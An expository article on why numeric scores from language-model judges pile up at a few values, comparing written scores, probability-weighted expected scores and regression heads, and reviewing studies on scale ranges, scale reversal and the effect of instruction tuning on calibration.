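# Calibration of numeric scores from language models: why ratings pile up at a few values and how fine-tuning and regression heads change them

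## How a language model produces a score

A language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. People also use these models to grade web pages, essays or other models' answers with a number. Software then acts on the number, for instance by keeping every page with a score above 0.7. This works only if a 0.7 from the model means about the same as a 0.7 from a trusted human grader, and often it doesn't. The model's scores tend to gather at a few values, sometimes at the two ends of the scale, even when the texts differ by small degrees. Why they gather, and what a user can do about it, depends a good deal on how the model produces the number.

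A user can get a score from a language model in three ways, and the three scores may differ. For example, a prompt might contain the search query "how to descale a kettle", a page about cleaning coffee machines with vinegar, and an instruction to rate the page's relevance from 0 to 1. The user can read the score the model writes, such as "0.85". The user can instead average all the scores the model could have written, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Or the user can ignore the written output and attach a regression head, a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state into a number.

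### Tokens and probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words; numbers and punctuation break up into tokens too. Given the text so far, the network computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

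A program then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" turns up in about 8 draws out of 100. Temperature changes the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the next one.

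With sampling, two runs of the kettle prompt may give 0.85 and 0.7 even though the model and the page haven't changed. A lower temperature makes the runs agree more often, but it doesn't make the score more accurate, because it only favors the output that was already most probable.

### What training rewards

The probabilities come from the network's weights, which developers set in stages. Jurafsky and Martin count four in modern models. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference training, the model is given two responses to the same instruction, one marked as better, and learns to produce the better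 kind. Finally, reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer trains it to reason in several steps. None of these stages is designed to match a particular grader's scale.

Pretraining and instruction tuning both measure error with cross-entropy. At each position, this loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split among other tokens. Suppose the correct grade is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.6. The loss is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms) whether the other 0.4 goes to "4", which is one point off, or to "0", which is three points off.

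Squared error, $(y - \hat{y})^2$, is the usual measure when the target $y$ is a number and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and it does distinguish the two cases. The probability-weighted average is 3.4 if the remaining probability is on 4, and 1.8 if it is on 0, so the squared errors are 0.16 and 1.44. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of cross-entropy in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*. They point out that when the target is 1, the loss does not account for 11 being a worse answer than 1.1. Someone with graded examples can therefore train a model further in more than one way, including next-token fine-tuning, which applies cross-entropy to the written grade, and regression-aware fine-tuning, which applies squared error to the probability-weighted average.

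### Reading what the model writes

A verbalised score is a rating that the model writes out as text. It is the easiest kind of score to get, because it works even with a proprietary model available only through a website or a programming interface. A user can also ask for one without first training the model on the task, which is called zero-shot scoring.

A score such as "0.85" is rarely one token. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* that a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split 3.85 into "3", "." and "85" or into "3", ".", "8" and "5". According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 break numbers into single digits, whereas Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have tokens for several digits. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Eliciting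 Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that each token also requires another pass through the network.

With single-digit tokens, the probability of the whole score is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{0.85}) = P(\text{0}) \cdot P(\text{.} \mid \text{0}) \cdot P(\text{8} \mid \text{0.}) \cdot P(\text{5} \mid \text{0.8})$$

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) applies this rule to two-digit answers. The digit "2" begins both 2 and 23, so it counts as the answer 2 only if the number ends there. Decimals need the same precaution, because an "8" after the decimal point may be the end of 0.8 or the start of 0.85.

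On a scale from 0 to 1, the first token carries very little information because every score below the maximum starts with "0". The first decimal largely determines the score, and the model generates it before the second. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable score. Suppose that after "0." the model gives "8" a probability of 0.5 and "7" a probability of 0.4. The most likely next digit is "5" in both cases, with a probability of 0.4 after "8" and 0.9 after "7". The score 0.75 then has a probability of 0.36, and 0.85 has a probability of only 0.20. Greedy decoding still produces 0.85 because it selects the most probable token at each step.

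### Averaging over the scores it could have written

The simplest remedy is to give each permitted score a token of its own. The kettle prompt can ask for a whole number from 0 to 4, and the user divides by 4 afterwards. The probabilities that the model gives to "0", "1", "2", "3" and "4" as its next token are the score-token probabilities, and their weighted average is the expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_s s \cdot p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)}$$

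If the page about coffee machines gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45 for scores 0 to 4, the most likely score is 4. Greedy decoding therefore writes "4", which becomes 1.0 on the original scale. The expected score is 3.1, or 0.775 on the original scale. A second page with a probability of 0.98 on "4" would also get a written score of 1.0, although its expected score would be much higher.

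The most likely score is the best choice when only an exact match counts. The mean is best when the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size, which is why *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict human ratings. Both claims assume the probabilities are accurate. If they are badly skewed, the mean will be too.

The model always gives a little probability to tokens that are not permitted scores, such as a space or the word "The", and the division in the formula removes it. Some services report only the few most probable tokens, so part of the distribution may be missing. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* flags cases in which the visible valid answers cover less than 90 per cent of the probability. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, warn that a judge model does not always begin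 its reply with the verdict, so the user has to find the position where the score appears. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities at that position depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

A new type of product generates no text. One example is Jev, a "decision model" that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. According to *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Jev takes a question and an ordered list of levels, such as "not relevant" to "perfectly relevant", and returns a probability for each level. The same arithmetic then gives the expected score.

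### Attaching a regression head

Before a network produces logits it holds the text as lists of numbers, its internal representation. A regression head takes one such list, $\Phi(x)$ for input text $x$, and computes

$$\hat{y} = b + w^{\top}\Phi(x)$$

with a weight for each number in the list and one constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$, usually by squared error on texts that already have grades, and may adjust the rest of the model too. There is no decoding and no choice of token, so the output can fall anywhere on a continuous scale. It can even fall outside the scale, at 1.07 for instance, unless a further function squeezes it into range.

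Heads can be very small. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, attach a head with 2,305 parameters to a two-billion-parameter model and leave the model itself unchanged. Their head estimates whether the model's own answer is correct, not a rating, but it is built in much the same way as a head that produces ratings.

A regression head needs access to the model's internal representation, which the makers of proprietary models generally do not expose. It also has to be trained on graded examples, because an untrained head returns a meaningless number, whereas a verbalised score needs no such training. Ji and colleagues add that a head gives no written critique with its score.

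### Ratings, event probabilities and confidence

A number between 0 and 1 can be a rating, an event probability or a confidence, and people who work with model scores often confuse them. A rating places a text on a scale, where 0.5 means "half relevant" or whatever the scale's midpoint stands for. An event probability is the chance that a statement is true. A confidence is the chance that the model's own answer is right, and it is called a verbalised confidence when the model writes the number out.

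Search evaluation shows how much a rating can differ from the probability of an event. Zhuang and colleagues use a four-point scale on which 0 means irrelevant, 1 means related without answering the query, and 2 and 3 count as relevant. A passage that is certain to get a 1 and a passage that is equally likely to get a 0 or a 2 both have an expected grade of 1, but the probability of relevance is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Dividing the expected grade by 3 and treating the result as a probability would give one third for both passages, which is wrong in each case.

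A model's rating is distinct from its confidence in that rating. A model may put nearly all its probability on "0" for a page about bicycle repair, which is a very low rating held with high confidence. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, give the example of a score of 4 out of 5, which may come from a distribution concentrated on 4 or from one spread across the scale. The mean of the distribution is the rating, and its spread is a sign of how uncertain the rating is. Much of the research on numbers that models write is about verbalised confidence, and its findings apply to ratings of other texts only by analogy.

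### Why the right order is not enough

A score is wrong only relative to a reference judge, the human panel or stronger model whose grades serve as the standard. The choice of judge matters because people use scales differently. Hashemi and colleagues found that their annotators had quite different habits when answering the same four-point question, so no single set of scores could match them all.

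Calibration means that among items with score $s$, the reference judge's average grade is $s$. Discrimination is how well the scores separate items that the judge grades high from those it grades low. Either can exist without the other. Alves and Vermeersch give the extreme case of a system that reports the overall rate of correct answers as its confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Conversely, squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps the items in the same order but destroys any calibration the scores had.

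Some uses of a score depend only on the order it gives. A search engine that always shows ten results needs only a ranking. But choosing how many results to show, or how many passages to send to another model that charges per token, requires an estimate of where results stop being relevant, which a ranking doesn't provide. Ji and colleagues draw a similar distinction in automated theorem proving. Choosing which proof step to try next takes only a ranking, but a training procedure that uses the score as a reward depends on its size.

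A shifted scale can greatly change how much data a filter keeps. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a Llama 3 model graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A linear regression then learned to predict those grades from a numerical representation of each page, using little enough compute to score the entire collection. *From Data to Device* (2026) uses the same method for a German language model. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the English collection keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3 and 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. A scorer that ranked every page correctly but graded each one point too high would therefore keep 5.4 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3, about four times the intended amount.

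Distorted scores can also change averages, which developers rely on when they grade the outputs of competing models. Suppose the reference judge gives two answers from system A 0.6 each, and two answers from system B 0.2 and 0.9. System A has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.55. A model judge that pushes low and high scores towards the ends of the scale might turn 0.2 into 0.05, 0.6 into 0.50 and 0.9 into 0.99. The answers stay in the same order, but system B now has the higher average, 0.52 to 0.50.

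## Which numbers models write, and how the scale affects them

Counting how often a model writes each score shows whether its scores bunch together, and where. The user also needs the reference judge's grades for the same texts, because a model may be right to give one score often. If 80% of the answers in a sample deserve full marks, a good scorer will give full marks about 80% of the time.

### Inspecting a set of scores

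Suppose human graders and a model rate the same 100 web pages from 0 to 4. The graders give 15 pages a 0, 20 a 1, 25 a 2, 25 a 3 and 15 a 4. The model gives 34 pages a 0, 5 a 1, 4 a 2, 9 a 3 and 48 a 4.

| Measure | Model | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common score | 48% | 25% |
| Share of the three most common scores | 91% | 70% |
| Distinct scores used | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Entropy | 1.75 bits | 2.29 bits |
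| Share at 0 | 34% | 15% |
| Share at 4 | 48% | 15% |

Entropy measures how evenly the scores spread over the available values:

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of texts with score $s$. Entropy is 0 if every text gets the same score, and 2.32 bits if five scores are equally common. It doesn't depend on which scores are common, so it would be the same if the model's two big piles were at 2 and 3. The shares of texts at the two ends of the scale provide that information, and here they show that the distribution is polarised. The number of distinct scores is the least useful measure in this example, because it includes 1, 2 and 3 even though the model gave those scores to only 18 pages in total.

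An average can hide the fact that a model's scores pile up at a few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers to the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. Its average over 150 gradings was a moderate-looking 5.03, but nearly all of its scores were 3.5 or 7.5. On the 15 answers that several graders marked, it gave no other score. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was with the scores rather than a failure to engage with the answers.

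If the model writes scores from 0 to 100 and the graders use five grades, the user should round the model's scores to the nearest grade before comparing entropies, or the difference in scales alone will make them differ. The user should also count replies with no score or an out-of-range score separately. Matching distributions do not prove calibration, because a model could use each score as often as the graders do and still give the scores to the wrong pages.

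### Confidence on a scale from 0 to 100

The most detailed counts come from research on verbalised confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of other texts.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and then state their confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. All the models used greedy decoding. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

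| Model | Most common confidence | Top three values | Distinct values, of 101 | Correct when writing the most common value | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
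| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

Every model used just three values for at least 78% of its ratings and left most of the scale unused. Each model's most common value also overstated how often its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100, meaning "absolute certainty", for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right, barely more than its 78% overall.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with the shares in the table. Dai and Wang report entropies from 0.95 bits, for Gemini, to 1.88 bits, but Gemini's shares imply an entropy of at least 1.37 bits. They also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If the shares are right, more than half of Gemini's wrong answers also got 100, and its AUROC could not be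 much above 0.6 even if its lower scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The paper's measures of discrimination therefore seem less reliable than its counts.

The evidence that scores concentrate at a few values is stronger, because the pattern also appears in smaller models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 or more for 91.7% of their answers, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

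Cacioli proposes a quick check before any finer analysis. A set of confidence scores fails if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the scores fall on one side of the midpoint. The first criterion also works well for ratings. The second requires comparing the scores with the reference judge's, because a collection of very good essays should score above the midpoint.

Replacing the numbers with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", didn't help. Five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, although all of them had answered at least 59% correctly with the numeric prompt. The class prompt included an instruction to give no reasoning and referred to "the answer above", so its wording may have caused the drop. Even so, changing the response format can reduce accuracy on the task as well as the quality of the scores.

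### Finer, coarser and shifted scales

If a model uses only 20 or so of 101 values, a shorter scale might lose nothing. Dai and Wang repeated their test with whole-number scales ending at 5, 10, 20 and 50, and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the scales with a measure called meta-d′, which comes from psychological research on how well people judge their own performance:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

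$H$ is the share of correct answers given with high confidence, and $F$ is the same share for wrong answers. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by a similar measure for the task itself gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence scores have lost no information.

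The average ratio was 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models did best on 0–20. The gain over 0–100 was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, and it stayed the same for both when Dai and Wang raised the temperature to 0.3 and then to 1. The gain also persisted under two changes of wording, which they tried only with GPT-5.2.

The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain than this consistency suggests, because it rests on the same kind of measure as the doubtful AUROC. The line between high and low confidence also falls differently on each scale. With a cut-off at 0.9 of the range, "high" means 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only the maximum on 0–10 and 0–5. The effect on calibration also depends on how the scores are grouped. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.082 to 0.054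 with groups of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with groups containing equal numbers of answers. The 0–20 scale is worth trying for confidence scores, but it hasn't been proven to be the best, and this study didn't test it for rating other texts.

Round numbers were less common on the shorter scale. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 wrote a multiple of five 94.2% of the time on the 0–100 scale and 61.3% on the 0–20 scale. A model that used every value equally would write one 21% and 24% of the time, respectively.

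Dai and Wang also raised the minimum while keeping the maximum at 100. Raising it to 20 changed little, but raising it to 60 lowered the efficiency ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The models did not spread their answers over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points of the 0–100 scale but only about 3 points of the 60–100 scale.

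Unusual ranges caused different problems. On scales of 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, between 68% and 83% of answers were still multiples of five, and the efficiency ratio fell by 0.06 to 0.10. The narrow range 3–38 was the worst, with between 8.6% and 21.2% of answers falling clearly outside it, depending on the model. Even moving the maximum from 100 to 97 lowered the ratio slightly for every model.

### Quality ratings on unusual ranges

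Ratings of other texts react to the range in much the same way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and requests and then rate the answers. They changed only the minimum and maximum in the rating prompt. To compare the results, they moved every score to a common scale:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = 100 \cdot \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

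| Permitted range | Most common score | Share of ratings | Value on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

A score of 7.0 is full marks on a scale ending at 7 but equals 80 out of 100 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, an average of 81.5% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–100 scale. A filter that kept only answers above 90 would therefore discard most of the answers it kept on the 0–100 scale, even with the same answers and judge.

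An odd maximum sometimes does little harm. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model usually wrote the true maximum, and its second most common rating, 2.00, converts to 95 on the common scale. The distortion is greatest when a familiar number lies some way below the top of a narrow range, because each tenth of a point is then a large share of the range. Familiarity doesn't obviously explain why 4.6 attracts so many ratings on a scale ending at 4.7.

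Ordinary ranges gave much closer results. On the scale from 0 to 1, average scores on the six sets of questions were between 0.5 and 4.4 points lower than on 0–5. Individual ratings changed more. On the set that tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, 28.1% of ratings changed by more than 10 points. The size of the changes also depended heavily on which model was the judge. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 5.3% of ratings from Qwen3.7-Plus changed by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% from GPT-5.4 and 99.1% from Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models' ratings usually changed less, but Qwen3-8B's changed less than Qwen3-32B's.

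Kim and colleagues used six of the scales to compare eight systems on two sets of questions, and the systems finished in the same order every time despite the changes in scores. A developer who only wants to know which system is best may therefore not notice that the scores have shifted.

The experiment measured consistency between scales but had no human ratings, so it could not show which scale was right. The large pile of scores at 5.0 may be partly deserved, since a strong model will get many mathematics problems completely right. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six datasets on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Over all the items, the models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and least well on the 0–10 scale. However, the best scale varied between datasets,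 and each dataset contributed only 25 items.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Dai and Wang, who found 0–5 the worst scale. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so their raters could write 3.5 or 4.2, whereas Dai and Wang's models could use only six whole numbers. Also, one study measured agreement with human ratings, and the other measured the separation of right from wrong answers.

### Reversing the scale

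A model's ratings should depend only on what the scores mean, but they can also depend on how the prompt orders and labels the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on five judge models that rated answers from 1 to 5. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 52%. For most of the judges, the overall distribution hardly moved, so a histogram alone would not have shown that many individual scores had changed.

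Some of those changes may be noise, because a judge can give different scores in two identical runs even at a temperature of 0. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated the two effects. They ran each judge twice with the normal scale and once with a reversed scale, on which 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. They then converted each reversed score $s$ back to $6 - s$ and calculated

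$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of items with the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share with the same score in the normal and reversed runs. A judge that followed only the descriptions would have a $\Delta$ near zero.

The digits themselves influence ratings, though by very different amounts. Some scores change even between identical runs, so the effect of reversing the scale is the additional drop in agreement, $\Delta$. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B's agreement fell from 98% in identical runs to 81% after the reversal, a drop of 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell from 86% to 82%, a drop of 4 points. Across seven judges and five datasets, $\Delta$ was positive in 34 of 35 cases and above 0.02 in 30.

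Averaging the normal score and the converted reversed score can offset part of this influence. In 13 of 14 cases, it brought the ratings of individual items closer to human ratings, though usually only slightly. For example, Gemma's rank correlation with the human ratings of the summaries rose from 0.394 to 0.408. Some of the gain may come from averaging breaking ties. Averaging also doubles the number of calls to the model.

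### A pile at the top, at both ends or in the middle

Some model judges don't favor high numbers. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician grades the drawing from 0 to 5. Low grades can indicate cognitive impairment. The researchers gave four models a description of each grade and 597 drawings, about 100 per grade. Because the true grades were about equally common, any pile-up at particular scores had to come from the models.

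GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. The other models also avoided the ends of the scale. GPT-5 was within one point of the human grade for 92% of the drawings, so a user who checked only that figure would have thought it reliable. But it misgraded most of the worst drawings, which matter most in screening.

Some movement away from the ends is inevitable, since a rater who misjudges a 0 can only score it too high. Two comparisons suggest that this doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, more than it gave to drawings that deserved a 5. And 34.0% of its grades were errors towards the middle, against 25.6% for an image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on graded drawings. Adding thirty graded examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on true 5s from 22% to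 52%, but on true 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it made the model cautious, made the scores worse.

When a model rates single answers with nothing to compare them to, its ratings typically pile up near the maximum. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), most answers seem strong in isolation, so many receive the same high rating. The clock study differed by supplying a description of every grade, including as many terrible drawings as excellent ones, and using images. No study here changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

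There is less evidence that written ratings pile up at both ends of the scale. The Thai exam scores come closest, but their two piles are at 3.5 and 7.5 rather than at the limits of the scale. They resemble pass-or-fail decisions written as numbers. One would expect two piles when the task is really a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proof is correct, and in that case they may be right because the reference grades also form two piles. Two piles are a fault when the reference judge uses the middle of the scale.

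Which scores are most common can depend as much on the model as on the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rated the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the scale, while two Qwen3 models put most of theirs near 10. Li, Dou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers it graded, while Mistral-Small gave more 4s than human graders did.

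Models that rank texts about equally well can still give them very different scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each model's correlation with the human grades was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. The values where one model's scores pile up are therefore poor evidence of where another model's will.

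### Choosing a scale

The best-supported advice is to use a familiar range, such as 0–5 or 0–100, and to avoid narrow decimal ranges and high minimums. The studies of confidence and of quality ratings agree on this. A developer who needs scores between 6.2 and 7.2 can ask the model for scores from 0 to 5 and rescale them.

There is no comparable agreement on the number of steps. The evidence for 0–20 concerns confidence, and the evidence for 0–5 comes from 150 items on which raters could use fractions. A sensible starting point is the number of grades the software needs. Four well-described levels are enough to sort pages into four classes, but a short whole-number scale will produce many ties if the software has to choose the best of 50 similar answers. A short scale does have the practical advantage that each score can be a single token with a readable probability.

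The prompt should state what earns the highest and lowest scores, because this makes ratings on different scales more consistent. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give 7.2 to a fully correct answer and 6.2 to a completely wrong one, the share of mathematics ratings that differed by more than 10 points from those on 0–5 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, presumably because "fully correct" is less clearly defined for them. Listing the permitted scores helped less. These figures do not show that the instruction also brings scores closer to human grades.

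Before adopting a scale, the user should try two or three on texts that the reference judge has graded, including enough very good and very bad ones to test both ends of the scale. Running the preferred scale twice will show how much the scores vary by chance, and running it once in reverse will show how much they depend on the digits. If nearly every text gets the same score, the user needs a different prompt or read-out. Cacioli points out that rescaling cannot recover distinctions missing from the model's written scores.

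After that, the scale, the prompt and the model version should stay fixed. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing a model with a related version moved average essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1000. Re-scoring the same 20 essays after each change would have caught four of the five shifts he examined. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes model scores state the range, how they extracted the score from the reply, and whether they used the written score or an average over token probabilities. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a 4 means the same thing in two studies.

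## Why scores gather at the ends or at favourite numbers

The right remedy for scores that pile up at a few values depends on the cause. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, helps if the model spread its probability sensibly but wrote only the most likely score. It does little if the model gave almost all its probability to one score. Some proposed causes are supported by experiments in which researchers altered a model and its scores changed, while others are supported only by correlations.

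### When extreme scores are right

Scores that pile up at 0 or 1 may be correct, for example when the model is rating proofs that are either valid or invalid. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model answering multiple-choice questions is perfectly calibrated if it always gives the correct option a probability of 1.

When an outcome is uncertain, its score should be in the middle of the range. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the example of predicting from a CV whether an applicant will do well in a job. If 60 of 100 applicants with similar CVs do well, the calibrated score for each is 0.6, even though every outcome is either 0 or 1. So even if a reference judge gives only yes-or-no grades, the scores need not form two piles.

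A user can check a pile by averaging the reference grades of the texts in it. In the earlier example of 100 web pages, the model gave 48 pages a 4, while the graders gave 15 a 4, 25 a 3 and 25 a 2. Even if the model had picked the 48 best pages, their average grade would be only 3.1, so the pile at 4 is a fault whatever caused it.

### Writing only the most likely score

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to a score of 0 and 0.45 to a score of 1. Greedy decoding outputs 0, although the expected score is 0.45. The better number depends on how the user measures error.

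Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the reference judge would give the score $s$, and let $a$ be the score the user reports. The probability of a wrong score is $1 - p(a)$, which is lowest when $a$ is the most likely score. The average squared error is

$$\sum_s p(s)(s-a)^2 = \sum_s p(s)(s-\mu)^2 + (a-\mu)^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $a$, so the error is lowest when $a = \mu$, the expected score. In the example, reporting 0 is wrong 45% of the time and has an average squared error of 0.45. Reporting 0.45 is never exactly right, but its average squared error is about 0.25.

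Greedy decoding can produce a polarised distribution even from accurate probabilities. Suppose a model scores 100 texts as 0 or 1, and the texts fall into four groups of 25 for which it accurately gives the score 1 a probability of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the more probable score for each text, so it writes 50 zeros and 50 ones. The texts that received a 0 have an average reference grade of 0.25, and those that received a 1 have an average of 0.75. The written scores are therefore badly calibrated, even though the expected score for each group equals its average reference grade.

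Scores can also pile up away from the ends. If 3 is the most probable score for most texts on a scale from 0 to 4, greedy decoding produces a pile at 3. Wherever the pile is, calculating the expected scores for the same texts helps locate the cause. If the expected scores spread out and follow the reference grades, the differences between texts were lost when the model wrote its score. If they pile up where the written scores did, the probabilities themselves are too concentrated.

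### What instruction tuning did to income predictions

Cruz and colleagues found such concentrated probabilities in instruction-tuned models. They tested eight base models, the tuned version of each, and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt listed ten facts about an American survey respondent, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, with A and B as the options. They computed an event probability, rather than a rating, by dividing the probability of the higher-income letter by the combined probability of both letters and averaging the result over the two possible orders of the options.

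Base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while tuned models' scores were often near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B ranked people by income equally well before and after tuning, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its average confidence went from 0.07 below its accuracy to 0.22 above it. Tuned models' scores were polarised even when the task was uncertain. With two to ten facts in the prompt, the standard deviation of Mixtral 8x7B's scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned one.

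The same models did better when the prompt asked them to write the probability as a number. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of high earners across ten groups of similar scores.

| Tuned model | Error with A/B token probabilities | Error with written probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 |
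| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Eight of the nine tuned models, all but Yi 34B, had a lower error with written probabilities. Five of the base models improved and three got worse. Written probabilities usually separated high from low earners slightly less well. For instance, GPT-4o mini's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

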